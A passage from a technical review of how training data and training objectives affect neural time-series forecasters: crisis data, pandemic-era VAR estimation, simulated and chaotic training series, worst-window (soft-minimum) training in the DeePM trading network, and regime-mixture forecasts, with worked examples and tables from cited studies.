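A value below 1 means crisis data make the estimate more precise. The middle column of the table uses this formula with $k=3$ and $c=0.5$, the highest share that Wang, Fu and Fan allowed. The last column gives the variance if training divides each squared error by the variance of that day's noise, so that noisy days count for less.

| Noise in crises, as a multiple of calm noise | Equal weight for all days | Less weight for noisy days |
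|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 1.28 |

When a crisis widens the range of inputs without adding noise, crisis data cut the variance of the estimate to a fifth. When everything triples in size, as it does if the random shocks triple, crisis data make the estimate worse. Weighting removes most of the harm, and the value in the last row is still above 1, at 1.28, only because each crisis day replaced a more informative calm day. Adding correctly weighted crisis days to the full set of calm days could not make the estimate less precise.

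By this reasoning, crisis data should be more useful for forecasting volatility than for forecasting returns. In a crash, returns mostly become noisier. Volatility rises sharply, but the errors in forecasting it grow roughly in proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the inputs therefore cover a wider range while the noise stays about the same. In Brini's comparison, Log-HAR's proportional loss for one-day forecasts was slightly lower after March 2020 than before.

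The calculation assumes that the same relation holds in calm periods and crises. If it doesn't, crisis data add a bias that more data can't remove. In the earlier example, where calm months and crises had opposite slopes, the single fitted slope had the wrong sign for calm months. A network can avoid this by learning a separate rule for each regime, but only if the context window shows which regime applies, and five to nine days of prices may not be enough for that.

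Crisis data might also act as regularization, which discourages a network from fitting coincidences in its training data. Noisy examples can do this by making small accidental patterns harder to fit. But Wang, Fu and Fan's networks already had a penalty on large parameters, random omission of units during training, and a rule that stopped training when the validation error rose, so extra noise may have added little.

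### Studies in which leaving data out helped

Hafiz, Broekaert and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-criteria Approach to Evolve Sparse Neural Architectures for Stock Market Forecasting*, tested the reverse, whether older data might worsen forecasts made during a crisis. They forecast whether the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, would rise or fall the next day. An automated search chose each network's size and inputs, and the final test covered January to May 2021.

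In the pooled version, the networks trained on all data from January 2017 to August 2020. In the split version, they trained only on data from January 2019 onwards, and the search penalized designs that forecast 2017 and 2018 badly. The table shows average accuracy in the final test for three search settings, which differ in how strongly they favour simple networks.

| Priority of the search | Pooled data | Split data |
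|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| Balanced | 50.1% | 51.4% |
| Simplicity | 50.3% | 52.1% |

Hafiz and colleagues conclude that market behaviour before Covid differed enough to harm training, and they compare the older data to poisoned data. But their "within-COVID" training data begin in January 2019, and about 14 of the 20 months came before the crash. The experiment therefore compares recent data with a mixture of recent and older data, rather than crisis data with calm data, and it might have given the same result without a pandemic.

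The differences are also very small. The final test has about 100 trading days, so an improvement of one to two percentage points is one or two more correct forecasts. The paper reports p-values between 0.002 and 0.014 for accuracy, but these come from repeated runs of the search tested on the same days. They show that the split version was consistently better on those days, but they don't show whether it would be better in another five months.

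*Combining Independent Smart Beta Strategies for Portfolio Optimization* (Maguire, Moffett and Maguire, 2018) used AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, to pick shares from the S&P 500 each month. The method did no worse than usual during very unstable periods but badly right after them. Performance improved when training left out crisis months, those in which the index moved across a range of more than 17%, but the paper doesn't give the size of the gain.

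This fits the idea that noise from a crisis can worsen forecasts for the calmer period that follows. But the classifier trained on only the previous two months, so one volatile month made up half its data. The same month would matter much less in a ten-year training set. AdaBoost also gives extra weight to examples it gets wrong, which makes it unusually sensitive to noise. The team chose the 17% limit after looking at past data, so the gain may be smaller on new data.

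Some studies of neural networks in crises don't compare training with and without crisis data. Moews and Ibikunle (2020), in *Predictive intraday correlations in stable and volatile market environments*, report that their networks performed consistently in the 2007–08 crisis. They trained and tested the networks on different parts of the same data from 2003 to 2008, so their results can't show how networks trained without crisis data would have performed.

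Two experiments from earlier sections suggest that training on crisis data may have little effect on forecasts in ordinary periods. Training on 2020 hardly changed the post-crash error of Meyer and colleagues' transformer, and Kilic's results were broadly similar with and without 2008 in the training data. The additional data in both experiments included more than a crisis, so neither isolates the effect of crisis data.

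### How economists treated the first months of the pandemic

Economists faced the same choice in 2020 with a simpler model, the vector autoregression (VAR). A VAR forecasts several series together, such as employment, prices and industrial production, by regressing each one linearly on recent values of all of them. In spring 2020 these series moved so much that adding a few months of data could change coefficients estimated from decades of data.

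One option is to leave the crisis months out of the training data. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, estimated a VAR of 11 US series on data up to January 2020. They then used the same model to publish forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. New data set the starting point for each forecast but did not change the coefficients.

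Schorfheide and Song's model forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020. In April it had too little information about the collapse, and by June it was too pessimistic because it treated the collapse like an ordinary, lasting recession. From July onwards, its forecasts were about as good as the median of a survey of professional forecasters. In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2020, the forecasts looked more stable and reasonable with coefficients from before the crisis than with coefficients re-estimated on the latest data. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 from the estimation data and keeping later months.

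The alternative is to keep the extreme months but allow for larger shocks. Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, multiply the random shocks by a factor $s_t$, which is 1 before the pandemic. The factor has a separate value in each of the first three months and then declines towards 1:

$$s_{t^*+j}=1+(\bar s_2-1)\,\rho^{\,j-2},\qquad j\ge 2,$$

where $t^*$ is the first month of the pandemic, $\bar s_2$ the factor in the third month, and $\rho$ the rate of decline. All of these values come from the data.

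A month with a factor of $s_t$ gets a weight of $1/s_t^2$ when the coefficients are estimated. If its shocks are ten times as large as normal, the month counts for a hundredth of an ordinary one, which is almost the same as dropping it, so both methods can give similar coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri accept that dropping the months may be good enough for estimating coefficients, but they object that a forecaster who does so may underestimate how uncertain the future is.

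Schorfheide and Song tried this method in their own model and found the opposite problem. The forecasts were similar, but the intervals around them were far too wide because the factor declined slowly. For example, if the factor is 10 in the third month and $\rho$ is 0.8, shocks are still expected to be about twice their normal size ten months later. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long the extra uncertainty lasts, which is hard to estimate from one pandemic.

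In *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Marcellino, Clark and colleagues use a model that can treat an extreme month as a one-off outlier rather than a lasting change in volatility. Earlier models with changing volatility treated almost any increase as lasting, so two or three months of extreme data would have raised their volatility estimates for years. Unlike a rule written for March 2020, the new model could also handle a different kind of shock in the future.

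*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) considers adding a Covid variable to the VAR. This treats the pandemic as a missing input, like the movement data in electricity demand forecasting. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) combines the methods. It estimates its coefficients on data up to the end of 2019, adds a Covid factor estimated from 2020 and 2021, and adapts Lenza and Primiceri's method to allow for larger shocks.

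These economists all give the extreme months less than full weight when estimating how the series normally relate to each other. That supports the view that crisis noise can spoil a model for normal conditions. But four months are a tiny part of several decades of data, so dropping them loses little information. Dropping 2008 and 2020 from 20 years of share prices, by contrast, would remove much of what a network could learn about high volatility.

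Dividing each training error by the window's recent volatility applies the same idea to a neural network. Per-window normalization has a similar effect if the training error is measured in the rescaled units. Both methods keep crisis data in the training set without letting a few weeks dominate the average error.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would forecast volatility rather than share prices, which networks can barely predict whatever data they train on. It would also use markets in many countries. A local crisis, such as the one around Sri Lanka's default in 2022, makes one market turbulent while others stay calmer. Researchers could then train on calm and turbulent markets from the same dates, which would separate the effect of a crisis from the effect of older data.

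Four training sets of the same size would cover the main explanations:

| Training set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Calm | Calm markets only |
| Crisis | Half of the windows replaced by markets in crisis on the same dates |
| Weighted crisis | The same data as the crisis set, with less weight for volatile windows |
| Recovery | Half of the windows replaced by markets in the year after a crisis |

If models trained on the crisis set had lower errors on ordinary days than models trained on the calm set, crisis data would be beneficial. If the recovery set did equally well, the benefit would not depend on the crisis itself. If the weighted set did better than the unweighted one, that would show that noise had been part of the problem. A fifth set, with the crisis windows added to the full calm set, would show whether to keep crisis data that one already has.

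The researchers should choose network sizes and other settings using only validation data from calm periods. They should define ordinary test days in advance by the previous month's volatility, and score the first year after a crisis separately. They should report each network's error alongside the errors of the last-value forecast and Log-HAR on the same days.

Each crisis should count as one observation, however many networks and stocks the experiment includes. If training on crisis data improved forecasts after 76% of crises, the proportion in Wang, Fu and Fan's count, a sign test would need about 30 separate crises to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The United States has had eight recessions since 1969. A test based on the size of each improvement could need fewer crises, but only if the improvements were fairly consistent.

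## Does more complex or more varied training data help?

Training on more kinds of series usually makes a network better at forecasting series it was not trained on. There is much less evidence that harder series help. On everyday data such as electricity use and weather, adding simulated series raised the average error of three of five forecasters that already had plenty of real data.

### Volume, variety and complexity

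Volume is the number of observations in the training data, variety is the number of distinct processes that produced them, and complexity is how hard each series is to predict. Adding ten more years of one bakery's sales mainly increases volume. Replacing half of those years with tide heights and heart rates increases variety at the same volume. Switching to a bakery with more erratic sales increases complexity. A larger collection usually has more of all three, so a study that simply adds data can't show which one mattered.

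Complexity is the hardest to define, because a series can be hard to predict even if it follows an exact rule. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more, and repeats the process with the new number. The table shows the series produced from two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | Path A | Path B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.123 | 0.124 | 0.001 |
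| 2 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.872 | 0.936 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.488 | 0.744 | 0.256 |

The gap doubles at every step, and after eight steps it covers a quarter of the whole range. Systems with this sensitivity are chaotic. The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, is the average rate at which a small gap $\delta$ grows:

$$|\delta(t)|\approx|\delta(0)|\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

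Here $\lambda=\ln 2\approx 0.69$ per step. Vejendla (2025), in *Learning to Predict Chaos*, uses the exponent to estimate how long a forecast stays useful. If the forecaster's one-step error is $\varepsilon$ and the largest tolerable error is $\eta$, the forecast lasts for about

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\eta=0.1$, that is 6.6 steps under the doubling rule. A forecaster with a tenth of the one-step error would gain only 3.3 more.

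The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly a gap between two starting points grows or shrinks, not how much noise a series contains. Suppose two bakeries follow the rule with $\phi=0.6$ and get the same random surprises, but one sells 10 more loaves today. The gap shrinks to 6 loaves tomorrow and 3.6 the day after, so the exponent is negative. By this measure the bakery is simpler than the doubling rule, even though no forecaster can predict its random surprises.

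Spectral entropy measures how evenly a series' variation is spread over fast and slow cycles. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation at frequency $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$. It is zero for a single pure cycle and highest for white noise. Chaotic series also score high, so spectral entropy can't distinguish a series that follows an exact but hard-to-learn rule from noise, which contains nothing to learn.

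Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, measure how much the pattern varies from one window to the next. They cut a series into $N$ windows, each long enough for one context window and one target, and compute the strength of every frequency in window $i$. This gives a list of numbers $A_i$, with average $\bar A$ over all windows, and the complexity is

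$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert A_i-\bar A\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose each list had only one entry, which was 10 in half of the windows and 20 in the others. The average would be 15 and the complexity would be 25. If the entry were 15 in every window, the complexity would be zero. A series that alternates between calm and crisis therefore counts as complex, because its fluctuations are much larger in some windows than in others.

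### More systems, same number of time points

*Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) varied the number of processes while keeping the volume of training data fixed. The researchers started from 129 known chaotic systems, altered their parameters at random, and joined pairs so that one system drives the other. They kept the roughly 20,000 new systems that passed tests for chaos. Their network, Panda, is a version of PatchTST that also applies attention across a system's variables.

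They built eight training sets with the same total number of time points. The most varied set had one path from each of the 20,000 systems. The least varied had 128 paths from each of about 156 systems, with each path starting from a different point. They trained a network on each set and tested it on about 9,300 other systems, each built from at least one system held out of training. Error fell as the number of training systems rose. The main text shows this drop in a plot but doesn't give its size.

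Lai and colleagues' explanation is that extra paths from one system soon add only detail about how often it visits each region, while a new system provides new information about the overall shape of motion.

Another of their comparisons suggests how much suitable training data can matter. A 46-million-parameter version of Chronos had a median percentage error on the unseen chaotic systems of 38.2 when forecasting 128 steps ahead and 56.0 at 512 steps. After further training on the chaotic collection, the errors fell to 27.0 and 44.4. Both the type of data and the amount of training changed, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of variety alone.

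Evidence from real data is similar. In *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, Wu, Yu and Yang (2026) trained networks of the same design, with the same computing budget, on between one and 20 data sources, including rivers, road traffic, power systems and weather. When forecasting, each network also received a few past windows from the new system, with their outcomes. Networks trained on one source forecast that source well and others poorly. Training on more sources improved accuracy on unseen systems, even in fields absent from training, and left it largely unchanged on the systems used in training.

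In the 20-source network, each source received only about a twentieth of the training budget, yet accuracy on familiar systems hardly fell. It didn't clearly improve either, so variety mainly helped with series that were new to the network.

Wu and colleagues also compared the 20-source network with an LSTM trained on data from Central European rivers, which the 20-source network had not been trained on. The LSTM was more accurate during high flows and the 20-source network was more accurate at lower flows, so in this one case varied training helped more in ordinary conditions than in extreme ones.

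### Easy series first

Curriculum training reorders the training data without changing its content. Vejendla simulated more than 50 systems with many parameter settings, which gave over 20,000 series ranging from steady states and regular cycles to strong chaos. He trained a small GRU network on the most predictable series first, then added more chaotic ones by raising a limit on the Lyapunov exponent in stages. A second network trained on the same series in random order, and a third on a single chaotic system with 40 variables. All three processed the same number of examples.

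Each network then trained briefly on 5% of the training data from a real series and forecast the rest of that series step by step. The score is the average number of steps before the error exceeds a tenth of the series' standard deviation, so higher is better.

| Simulated data used first | Sunspots | Electricity demand | Heartbeat | Sea temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 18.5 | 22.1 | 11.8 |
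| One chaotic system | 15.8 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Many systems, random order | 25.6 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 20.3 |
| Many systems, easiest first | 36.1 | 45.8 | 55.7 | 28.9 |

Training on the easiest series first extended the useful forecast by 35 to 42% compared with random order. Training on many systems instead of one extended it by 62 to 76%. This change added variety but also lowered the average complexity, because the single system was strongly chaotic and the mixture included regular cycles. On a simulated test system, a network that began with the most chaotic series did worst. These results favour training on a broad range of series, including simple ones, over making the training data as hard as possible.

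The sizes of these gains need confirmation. The study compares only versions of the same network, so it doesn't show whether any of them forecast better than repeating the last value. The description of the data also contains an error. It lists 4,500 monthly sea temperatures, which would cover 375 years, far longer than the instrumental record.

### Giving complex series more weight

Wang and colleagues looked for a link between complexity and the lowest error that current networks can reach. They trained five models on each of 940 real series and kept the best result for each series. Their complexity measure correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of one plus the mean squared error. Three older measures of predictability had correlations between −0.23 and 0.03.

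They then used the measure to choose training data. Large pretraining collections contain many moderately complex series and few very complex ones, so the team pretrained two foundation models, Time-MoE and Sundial, sampling complex series more often than usual. Both models did better than with normal pretraining on the same collection, but the text gives no figure for the gain.

The team tested on 100,000 simulated series generated to differ from the pretraining data, so the test is reasonable for unfamiliar patterns but not for everyday ones. With a fixed number of training steps, drawing complex series more often means drawing simple ones less often, and the experiment doesn't measure how this affects accuracy on simple series.

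### Adding simulated series to plentiful real data

Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson ran a larger test in *Does Synthetic Data Help?* (May 2026). They trained five models, with and without simulated series, on seven standard datasets of electricity use, transformer temperatures, weather and road traffic. When all the real data was available, adding simulated series raised the error in 67% of trials.

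The effect of adding simulated data depended heavily on the model. When Cazaux and colleagues added as much simulated data as real data, the mean squared error fell by 2.3% for TimesNet and 1.6% for iTransformer, but rose by 6.2% for SegRNN, 8.1% for PatchTST and 19.2% for DLinear. They point out that TimesNet and iTransformer combine information from several series at once, while PatchTST and DLinear treat each series separately. This may explain the results, but five models are too few to establish it.

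The simulated series did harm, apparently by pulling the fitted function towards patterns that the test data didn't contain. Every model made ten passes through its training set, so adding simulated series didn't reduce the amount of real data it saw.

The type of simulated series also affected the error. The next table shows the increase in squared error, averaged over all five models on four of the datasets, again with equal amounts of simulated and real data.

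| Simulated series | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Seasonal cycles with a trend | 10.5% |
| Long memory, where shocks fade very slowly | 12.5% |
| Bursts of volatility and sudden spikes | 16.7% |
| Switches between regimes | 17.0% |

The two types of series that most resemble a financial crisis did the most damage, and seasonal series did the least, probably because the real datasets are strongly seasonal. Cazaux and colleagues note that this ranking could reverse on financial data, which their study did not include.

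They also tried a curriculum that moved from simulated to real data. A gradual change gave almost the same error as a constant mixture, but an abrupt switch halfway through training raised the error by 24%. This curriculum isn't directly comparable with Vejendla's, which ordered simulated series by difficulty.

### When real data are scarce

Cazaux and colleagues tested whether simulated data helps more when real data is scarce by keeping only 10% or 25% of the real training windows. Across all datasets and both levels of scarcity, adding simulated series improved on the scarce real data alone in four of 16 combinations for TimesNet and three of 16 for iTransformer. In the best-known case, TimesNet trained on 10% of the weather data plus simulated series had an error of 0.2841, slightly below the 0.2850 it reached with all the real data. That difference is smaller than the typical variation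 between training runs, and the team had picked the best of three amounts of simulated data.

Sprangers and colleagues found a clearer benefit from pretraining. They compared NHITS trained only on simulated series with the same network trained only on real series from M4, a forecasting competition. With the shortest daily, monthly and quarterly histories (16 to 36 observations), training on simulated series gave errors 26 to 34% lower, but with full histories the errors were 7 to 17% higher. The two networks were equally accurate at between 84 and 317 observations, depending on the data's frequency.

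A simple calculation shows why the advantage reverses. With $n$ days of its own sales, a bakery can estimate $\phi$ with a variance of about $(1-\phi^2)/n$, which is $0.64/n$ if $\phi=0.6$. It could instead borrow the average $\phi$ from a collection of other series. If $\phi$ has a standard deviation of $\tau$ across the collection, the borrowed value has an expected squared error of about $\tau^2$. Borrowing is therefore better only if

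$$n<\frac{0.64}{\tau^2}.$$

Borrowing is better for the first 100 days if the collection contains similar bakeries and $\tau$ is 0.08, but for only the first four days if it contains all kinds of series and $\tau$ is 0.4. Variety makes the average less useful for any particular series. It helps a network only if the network can infer from the context window which kind of process generated the series.

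Even where pretraining helped, simpler methods were more accurate. Sprangers and colleagues report results for five frequencies, each at the shortest and longest histories. AutoETS or the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest error in nine of those ten cases. Their networks were very small, with fewer than 200,000 parameters, so larger ones may gain more from simulated data.

They also removed one family of simulated series at a time from the pretraining data. Without the classical family, which includes standard seasonal models, errors rose by about 2%. Without the family that includes changing volatility and switching regimes, errors rose by about 1%, although the opposite happened in an earlier run. Without the family that includes chaotic systems, errors fell by about 1%. That family also includes long-memory, bounded and cyclic series, so the improvement may not come from removing the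 chaotic systems.

### Mixing real and simulated data in pretraining

Large foundation models do seem to benefit from a mixture of real and synthetic data. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) pretrained a standard transformer on different collections of data and tested it on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks from many fields. Training only on KernelSynth, a generator of random trends and cycles, gave the worst results. Training only on real data was better, and a mixture was better still. All runs used the same number of training steps, context length and batch size.

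Besides real data and KernelSynth series, the mixture contained four million series made by blending real ones, so its advantage may come partly from the blends. Wen and colleagues warn that their comparisons changed the volume of data, its composition and the fields it covered at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of any one. Training each network for the same number of steps doesn't remove this problem, because training on a small collection repeats the same series more often.

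Another pair of models shows that the gain from a broader collection can be small. One was trained on four million blended series and the other on ten million, drawn from more datasets. Neither had trained on any of the test series in Qiao and colleagues' TIME benchmark, where the larger collection lowered the average scaled error from 0.669 to 0.660. This 1.3% improvement was statistically significant, but an average can hide losses on some tasks. The same improvement would result if errors fell by 2.5% on nine tasks in ten and rose by 10% on the tenth.

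The results of Wen and Cazaux are compatible because they concern different kinds of models. A foundation model has to forecast series that its developers have never seen, and a broad training collection is more likely to include similar series. A model trained for one dataset already has the most relevant examples, so simulated series can only supplement or dilute them.

### Everyday series and calm markets

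In the most direct test on everyday series, complexity made almost no difference. Cazaux and colleagues' generator has a difficulty setting that adds more cycles, noise and regime switches. The simulated series raised the error by 7.7 to 10.0%, whether they were easy, medium, hard or evenly spread over all levels. The even spread did slightly less harm than the others, and harder series did slightly more.

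Training on chaotic systems can transfer well to real series that follow similar physical laws. In *ChaosNexus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on Panda's simulated systems and used it to forecast temperatures at weather stations up to five days ahead. Without any training on weather data, the network had a mean error below 1°C and beat models trained on more than 470,000 weather samples.

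Liu and colleagues show that simulated chaotic systems have much higher spectral entropy than a group of standard datasets that includes electricity use and exchange rates. The variation in these everyday series is concentrated in fewer frequencies, such as those of daily cycles or slow drifts, and training data from chaotic systems contains few examples of this pattern.

Panda's training data also contain no random shocks or lasting changes, because the simulated paths follow exact equations and Lai and colleagues discarded any that failed tests for stable statistical properties. A network can learn many kinds of motion from these paths, but they include no examples of structural breaks.

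In a calm market, noise limits how much any training data can improve forecasts of share returns. If the predictable part of daily returns accounts for 0.5% of their variance, a perfect forecaster's squared error is only 0.5% lower than the error from forecasting the historical average. In a chaotic system without noise, almost all short-run error is avoidable, so better training data can make a large difference.

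In the accuracy-law study's exchange-rate data, the best network's error for all eight currencies was already lower than the complexity measure predicted. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on this dataset has probably reached its limit. Repeating the last value also gives a low error on exchange rates, so the network's low error doesn't imply skill.

General patterns are more likely to transfer to volatility. But ten years of trading provide about 2,500 daily values for a share, far more than the few hundred at which pretraining on simulated data stopped helping Sprangers and colleagues' network. Most of those days are calm, so a forecaster for ordinary markets has little need for examples from other sources, while one for crises has only a few episodes to learn from.

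## Can a forecaster be trained in advance to withstand bad periods?

Developers can prepare a network for bad periods without adding crisis data to its training set. They can give the worst past periods more weight in training, or have the network forecast a mixture of regimes so that it always assigns some probability to a turbulent one. Both approaches have improved average results in their developers' own tests over periods that include the Covid-19 crash, but there is little evidence on how much either helped during the crash itself.

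### Giving the worst windows more weight

Suppose training divides the history into $B$ windows, such as quarters, and a model scores $s_b$ in window $b$, where higher is better. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so a model can make up for terrible results in a few windows with very good results in easy ones. Maximizing the lowest score instead would ignore all windows but one. The soft minimum is a compromise:

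$$\text{softmin}_\tau(s) = -\tau \ln\left(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{-s_b/\tau}\right).$$

The exponential turns low scores into large numbers, which dominate the sum, and the logarithm converts the result back into a score. This score approaches the lowest score as the temperature $\tau$ nears zero and the average as $\tau$ becomes very large.

For window scores of 1, 1 and −2, the average is 0. With $\tau=1$, the exponentials are 0.37, 0.37 and 7.39. Their average is 2.71, so the soft minimum is $-\ln 2.71\approx -1$. With $\tau=0.2$, it is −1.78, closer to the worst window's score. At $\tau=1$, the bad window has 91% of the weight in training, and a small improvement there raises the soft minimum 20 times as much as the same improvement in either good window.

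The same weights come out of an imaginary game. An adversary reweights the past to make the model's average score as low as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights:

$$\min_q\ \left\{\sum_b q_b s_b+\tau\sum_b q_b\ln(Bq_b)\right\},\qquad \sum_b q_b=1.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when all windows have equal weight. At the minimum, $s_b+\tau\ln(Bq_b)$ is the same for every window, so $q_b$ is proportional to $e^{-s_b/\tau}$. Substituting these weights into the expression gives the soft minimum. In the example, the reweighted average is −1.73 and the penalty is 0.73, so their sum is again −1.

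Training against such an adversary is called distributionally robust optimization. The aim is to find the model with the best worst-case performance over a set of distributions around the training data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes the group version, in which the adversary can mix predefined groups freely and so puts all the weight on the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) applies the KL version to forecasting with electricity data.

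These methods have known weaknesses. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and cites a method that discards some of the highest-loss examples. In market data, this may mean discarding the crash itself. Large networks can also fit every training example perfectly and still fail on the worst group in new data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that worst-group training works in such networks only with strong regularization.

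### What worst-case training can cost

In the earlier market, returns average 1% in calm months and −5% in crisis months, calm months are five times as common, and the network can't tell the two apart. Ordinary training gives a forecast of 0%, with a squared error of 1 in calm months and 25 in crisis months. Training to minimize the larger of the two errors gives a forecast of −2%, with a squared error of 9 in both, but raises the average error across all months from 5 to 9.

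Worst-case training loses more accuracy in calm months if crises are also noisier. Suppose returns vary around those means with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in calm months and 8 in crises. The worst-case forecast is then −5% every month. The squared error falls from 89 to 64 in crises but rises from 5 to 40 in calm months. Most of the crisis error is unavoidable, but training still prioritizes reducing it. Measuring each window's error against a baseline, or dividing it by the window's volatility, reduces this problem.

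In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) tested worst-case training on simulated series of 16 values. Their networks estimated how strongly a forecast should react to the latest value. The network trained with a soft worst case had the lowest maximum error, and its error varied less across kinds of series, but no method was best for every kind.

Simulation lets the researchers generate many series from the same process, so a high average error means that the process is hard for the network. A bad quarter in a real market happens only once, so a high error in that quarter may just be bad luck.

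### DeePM: a trading network trained on its worst quarters

*DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) uses the soft minimum to train a network that trades 50 futures and currency contracts. For each contract, the network outputs a trading position rather than a forecast, as a number between −1 and 1 that sets the direction and size of the bet.

Training maximizes the Sharpe ratio after trading costs, plus a small multiple of the soft minimum of the Sharpe ratios in separate 63-day windows. The inputs come only from daily closing prices. An LSTM with attention processes each contract's history. Further layers share information between contracts, partly along a fixed map of economic links, such as the link between oil and the Canadian dollar.

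The main comparison is with the Momentum Transformer, an earlier network that resembles the part of DeePM that handles each contract separately. The team trained it without the soft minimum. They retrained both networks every five years on all earlier data, starting in 1990, so the training data for the versions that traded in March 2020 apparently included 2008 but not the pandemic. The table gives Sharpe ratios after costs.

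| Strategy | 2010–2025 | 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeePM | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| DeePM without the soft minimum | 0.68 | not reported |
| Momentum Transformer | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Holding all contracts at equal risk | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Following each contract's 12-month trend | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Without the soft minimum, DeePM did about as well as the Momentum Transformer. With the soft minimum but without sharing information between contracts, it still scored 0.83. The change in training therefore seems to explain more of DeePM's lead than the new architecture does.

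However, the soft minimum doesn't seem to have protected DeePM against losses. The model's largest fall from a peak was 16.0% with the soft minimum and 13.0% without it. Wood and colleagues explain that the version without it settled into positions that it rarely changed, holding them for 18 days on average, compared with seven days for the version with it. The soft minimum apparently helped training find a more active and profitable strategy.

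Chance also affects which windows get the most weight. An annualized Sharpe ratio over 63 days has a standard error of about 2, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would score below −1 in roughly one quarter in six. The paper mostly gives the temperature as 0.2, but gives it as 0.5 in one passage. At 0.2, a window that scores −2 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores −1. Some of this weight probably goes to unlucky quarters rather than difficult regimes. Lower and higher temperatures both did worse, with Sharpe ratios of 0.83 at 0.05 and 0.85 at 1.

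The results show no obvious loss of performance in ordinary periods. If volatility was similar throughout, the Sharpe ratios implied by the table for 2010–2019 are about 1.0 for DeePM and 0.8 for the Momentum Transformer. DeePM's lead would then be about 0.2 in the calmer decade and 0.4 after it. But these are two different networks, so measuring the effect of the soft minimum alone would require results with and without it for each period.

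### How far to trust the backtests

All of these results come from backtests (simulated trades on past prices) by DeePM's developers. Over 16 years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25, as large as the apparent effect of the soft minimum. The two versions' returns are probably correlated, which would make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't test the difference. DeePM's lead over holding all the contracts has a t-statistic of 1.85 for the full period and 1.16 since 2020, both below the usual threshold of about 2.

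The paper also describes the reference version in these comparisons as the best-performing one. If the team identified it from the test results, removing any component would tend to look harmful.

Other trading studies give reasons for caution. In *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026), a transformer had the highest Sharpe ratio across all types of futures. Its t-statistic was about 2, which was not significant after correcting for the number of strategies tested, and the estimated probability that it was better than simple trend following was only 0.68. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) tested 16 network designs on 15 years of futures data, and several widely used ones did worse than a simple autoregression.

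A model's early success in a crisis can also fade. In a study that ended in April 2020, an LSTM did well at the start of the pandemic and was ahead of a standard portfolio method on 72% of days. When *Enhancing Portfolio Optimization with Deep Learning Insights* (2026) repeated the test, the LSTM was ahead on 48% of days from May 2020 to the end of 2023, and the difference between the two methods was no longer significant.

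### Forecasting several regimes at once

A network that forecasts a whole distribution can be prepared for a crisis with only slightly worse forecasts in ordinary periods. Suppose daily returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1% in calm markets and 4% in crises. One forecast uses only the calm distribution, and another includes a 2% chance of a crisis. A common score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual return, so lower scores are better.

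If the market falls 6%, the first forecaster scores 18.9 and the second scores 7.3. On calm days, the second scores at most 0.02 worse. Allowing for a crisis therefore improves the average score if such a fall happens more than about once in 570 trading days. Both forecasters predict a mean of zero, so allowing for a crisis doesn't make the single-number forecast more accurate.

*Heads, Not Backbones* supports this reasoning for monthly S&P 500 returns. Using a mixture of four normal distributions instead of one improved the skill score by 6.9 percentage points at a six-month horizon in the Covid period, and by 5.0 points at a one-month horizon in a long bull market. The squared errors of the mean forecasts did not differ significantly.

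The mixture did worse on the most extreme losses. Its estimate of the 1% value at risk had an error score 7.2% higher than that of a simpler network with fixed normal errors. GARCH with a mixture for the remaining errors, a simple alternative, was also stronger at short horizons. It improved the one-month score by 12.9%, about twice as much as the best neural network did.

### How DeRegiME mixes regimes

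Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026), in *DeRegiME*, combine a mixture of regimes with heavy-tailed errors. For a context window $x$ and a forecast $h$ steps ahead, the distribution is roughly

$$p(y\mid x,h)=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\pi_r(x,h)\;t\big(y;\ \mu(x,h)+\delta(x,h),\ \sigma_r,\ \nu_r\big).$$

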